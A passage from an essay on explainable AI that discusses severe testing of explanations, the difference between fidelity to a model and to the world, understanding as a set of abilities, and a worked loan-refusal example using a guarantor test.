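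This goes a little too far. People who search for a confirming study may find one even if other studies contradict it, and the single-target compounds show that caffeine isn't enough by itself. Boge and Mosig also describe a better test, comparing a large and varied group of compounds that contain caffeine with a similar group that don't. Still, the chemists had a claim that later evidence could have contradicted, and a list of Shapley values doesn't provide one.

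Boge and Mosig contrast this with a network that identified tumours in images of tissue. A heatmap suggested that the network was responding to cancerous regions, but it might have been responding to bright pixels. Researchers checked by staining the tissue with dyes that reveal tumours, and the results fitted the first explanation. This was a proper test, but it helped to explain only the network's output and taught researchers nothing new about cancer.

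Tests like these complement the agreement among independent methods that Schuster and Boge recommend. Ayonrinde and Jaburi demand falsifiable explanations of what happens inside the network, and these tests extend that demand beyond it.

### Accurate about what, and how often?

The difference between the caffeine and tumour cases illustrates what Watson (2022) calls ambiguous fidelity in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*. People want explanations to be faithful but often don't say whether they mean faithful to the model or to the part of the world the model describes.

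Watson imagines a patient, Jack, whom a model diagnoses with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. The treatment is dangerous, so Jack and his doctor want to know the reason for the diagnosis. They find that the model no longer diagnoses the disease if they enter a lower heart rate. This fact about the model is easy to establish, but Jack's heart rate may be only a sign of some hidden process that causes the disease. In that case, a drug that slowed his heart would change the diagnosis but leave him just as ill.

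Researchers have argued at length about two ways to measure a feature's importance, and Watson thinks they were really answering different questions. Let *Xⱼ* be the feature, *X₋ⱼ* all the others, *Y* the outcome, and ⊥ mean "is statistically independent of". The two kinds of measure test different hypotheses:

marginal: *Xⱼ* ⊥ {*Y*, *X₋ⱼ*}

conditional: *Xⱼ* ⊥ *Y* | *X₋ⱼ*

The first hypothesis is that the feature is unrelated to the outcome and to all the other features. The second is only that the feature adds no information about the outcome once the others are known. A postcode that is correlated with debt, but has no further connection with repayment, would violate the first hypothesis and satisfy the second.

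Many marginal methods shuffle one feature among the cases and measure how much worse the model performs. If a medical model uses both sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy will produce pregnant men. The model was not trained on such patients and may do badly on them, so pregnancy may look important even if it has nothing to do with the outcome. Watson still recommends marginal measures for auditing a model, because an auditor wants to know what the model relies on, even if the test cases are unrealistic. Someone who wants to discover the cause of a disease needs conditional measures.

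Watson also complains that popular XAI methods don't report how often they are wrong. Wachter and colleagues, for instance, showed that a linear explanation of a single prediction can give the same feature a positive, negative or zero weight, depending on how wide a neighbourhood it covers. A user who sees only one weight can't tell that another was possible. Slack and colleagues used data on reoffending to build a racist classifier that passed fairness audits with both LIME and SHAP.

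Watson proposes severe testing as the remedy, the same standard that Kästner and Crook applied to the curve detectors. Watson takes the idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo and defines it by two low error rates, one for rejecting true claims and one for accepting false ones. The audits of the racist classifier would have given the same reassuring result whether or not it was racist, so the result was no evidence either way.

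### What an explanation lets people do

Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, start from the person who receives the explanation. They propose describing understanding as a set of abilities, because researchers can test what people can do more easily than what goes on in their minds. Drawing on philosophy, psychology, education and AI, they identify six groups of abilities: recognizing, assessing, predicting, intervening, explaining and designing.

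Different people need different interpretations of a model. In the example of a hiring system, a rejected applicant wants to understand one result, a manager has to understand how the system uses information about applicants in general, and a developer has to understand how the code does this. For the lending model, recognizing might mean knowing that "debt 0.5" refers to a share of the score. Predicting would mean being able to say what the bank will decide about someone else, and intervening would mean being able to get a different decision.

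Speith and colleagues also distinguish between a system being fair and people knowing whether it is. An explanation mainly helps people know whether the system is fair. It helps make the system fair only if someone uses what they have learned to change it.

Some tests of ability depend on whether an explanation is true as well as on whether the applicant understands it. An applicant who believes something false about the model will eventually make a wrong prediction, but how soon depends on which cases the test includes. An applicant who believes the bank's false statement that it refuses everyone with high debt will predict three of the four possible decisions correctly, and will go wrong only about someone with high debt and a good income. If the researchers leave out that case, the applicant will predict every decision correctly despite believing a false explanation. A test of ability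 therefore has to be severe in Mayo's sense. The ability to explain is even less reliable evidence of truth, because people can put a false account into their own words just as easily as a true one.

### Caution or exclusion?

These standards apply to the two rival explanations of the loan refusal, that the bank was being cautious and that it wanted to keep poor people out. Both explain the bank's conduct rather than its model, so by Watson's distinction no attribution method will help choose between them.

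To choose between them, someone has to find evidence that they predict differently. Suppose the applicant comes back with a guarantor, a person who promises to repay the loan if the applicant can't. A cautious bank would probably agree to lend, because its risk has fallen. A bank that wanted to exclude the poor would probably still refuse. Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis *H* explains a piece of evidence *E*, which, leaving out the background knowledge, is

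[*P*(*H* | *E*) − *P*(*H* | not *E*)] / [*P*(*H* | *E*) + *P*(*H* | not *E*)]

where *P*(*H* | *E*) is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. It runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that *H* explains *E* perfectly, and −1 means that *H* would perfectly explain the absence of *E*.

Suppose caution and exclusion seem equally likely beforehand, and a cautious bank would accept the guarantor 90% of the time but an excluding bank only 20%. An acceptance then raises the probability of caution from 50% to about 82%, and a refusal lowers it to about 11%. As an explanation of an acceptance, caution scores about 0.76 and exclusion about −0.66.

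The test isn't very severe, since it would wrongly clear one excluding bank in five and wrongly condemn one cautious bank in ten. A regulator could do better by examining many applications with guarantors, especially those from people who didn't know anyone was watching. The percentages are invented, and a consumer group might think that excluding banks accept guarantors more than 20% of the time. The two sides could then investigate that disagreement.

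Each explanation enables the applicant to do different things, but that doesn't settle which is true. An applicant who thinks the bank is being cautious will look for a guarantor or collect proof of past repayments, while one who thinks it is excluding poor people will try another lender or complain to the regulator. It matters which explanation is true because acting on the wrong one may be a waste of time.

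Even a perfect guarantor test would establish only the bank's motive, and a cautious rule may still shut out most of the town's poor. People who call the rule exclusionary for that reason may argue well or badly, for example about how many reliable borrowers it turns away, but the test doesn't help us judge those arguments.

### Understanding and feeling that one understands

Psychological studies show why nobody should judge an explanation by how satisfied its audience is. Speith and colleagues cite an experiment by Rozenblit and Keil, who had people rate their understanding of everyday objects and then used explanations with diagrams to measure it. The participants were consistently overconfident. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite Tania Lombrozo's finding that the type of explanation people receive, such as mechanistic or functional, can change which features they consider important when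 classifying something. If this also holds for loan decisions, two true explanations of the same refusal could leave applicants with different ideas of what mattered.

Explanations can also badly mislead people. Watson describes a study in which Pruthi and colleagues manipulated the weights that a language-processing model appeared to give to different words, which made a discriminatory model look fair to participants. Experts can be misled too, since many of those Krishna and colleagues studied preferred explanations that matched their intuitions.

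Such studies can measure whether people follow an explanation, what they conclude from it and how much they trust it, but not whether it is true. Pruthi and colleagues could tell that their participants had reached the wrong conclusion only because they already knew that the model discriminated. If a bank surveyed its applicants and found that 90% were happy with its explanations, it still wouldn't know whether those explanations described its model accurately. To test whether the explanations people understand are also true, researchers need models whose workings they already know, and they have to include cases in which a plausible but false explanation would give the wrong answer.

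### Explanations that people can question

Letting people ask further questions is one way to narrow the gap between comprehension and truth. Watson's last complaint is that most XAI methods treat an explanation as a finished product, when it works better as a process involving at least two parties. Jack's doctor may want to know about cells and genes, while Jack wants to know whether he can avoid the treatment by changing his habits. Neither can list all their questions in advance, because one answer often raises the next question.

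Some methods already allow for this. Lakkaraju and colleagues, who had doctors in mind, let users choose which features an explanation should cover. Other researchers let applicants specify what they can change, so that a method doesn't recommend impossible changes, such as a lower age. Akula and colleagues built a system that people could question in ordinary language, but it needed a lot of manual work for each new application. Language models have since made conversation much easier, though someone still has to check their answers about a lending model by running the lending model.

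Conversation also gives the explainer more opportunities to steer the listener. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that a bank could choose explanations that discourage people from contesting a decision. They therefore want people to be able to argue about whether a decision was justified, not just receive information about it. This requires records outsiders can examine and an honest statement of where any approximation fails.

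The answers in a long conversation also have to be consistent with one another. A bank could answer each question with a different surrogate, and each might be accurate for its own case without adding up to a coherent account. In *Constructive Empiricism for Explainable AI*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues suggest building a scientific "theory" of a black-box model that can answer many different questions. They take their standard, empirical adequacy, from Bas van Fraassen, who also supplied the best-known argument that explanation depends on context. In his philosophy of science, constructive empiricism, a theory is empirically adequate if its claims about observable things are true, whether or not its claims about unobservable things are.

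What counts as observable in a model depends on the observer. An applicant can see only decisions, so a program that counts flags and one that checks income before debt would look the same to them, and a theory based on either would be adequate. An engineer who can record the intermediate steps could rule one out.
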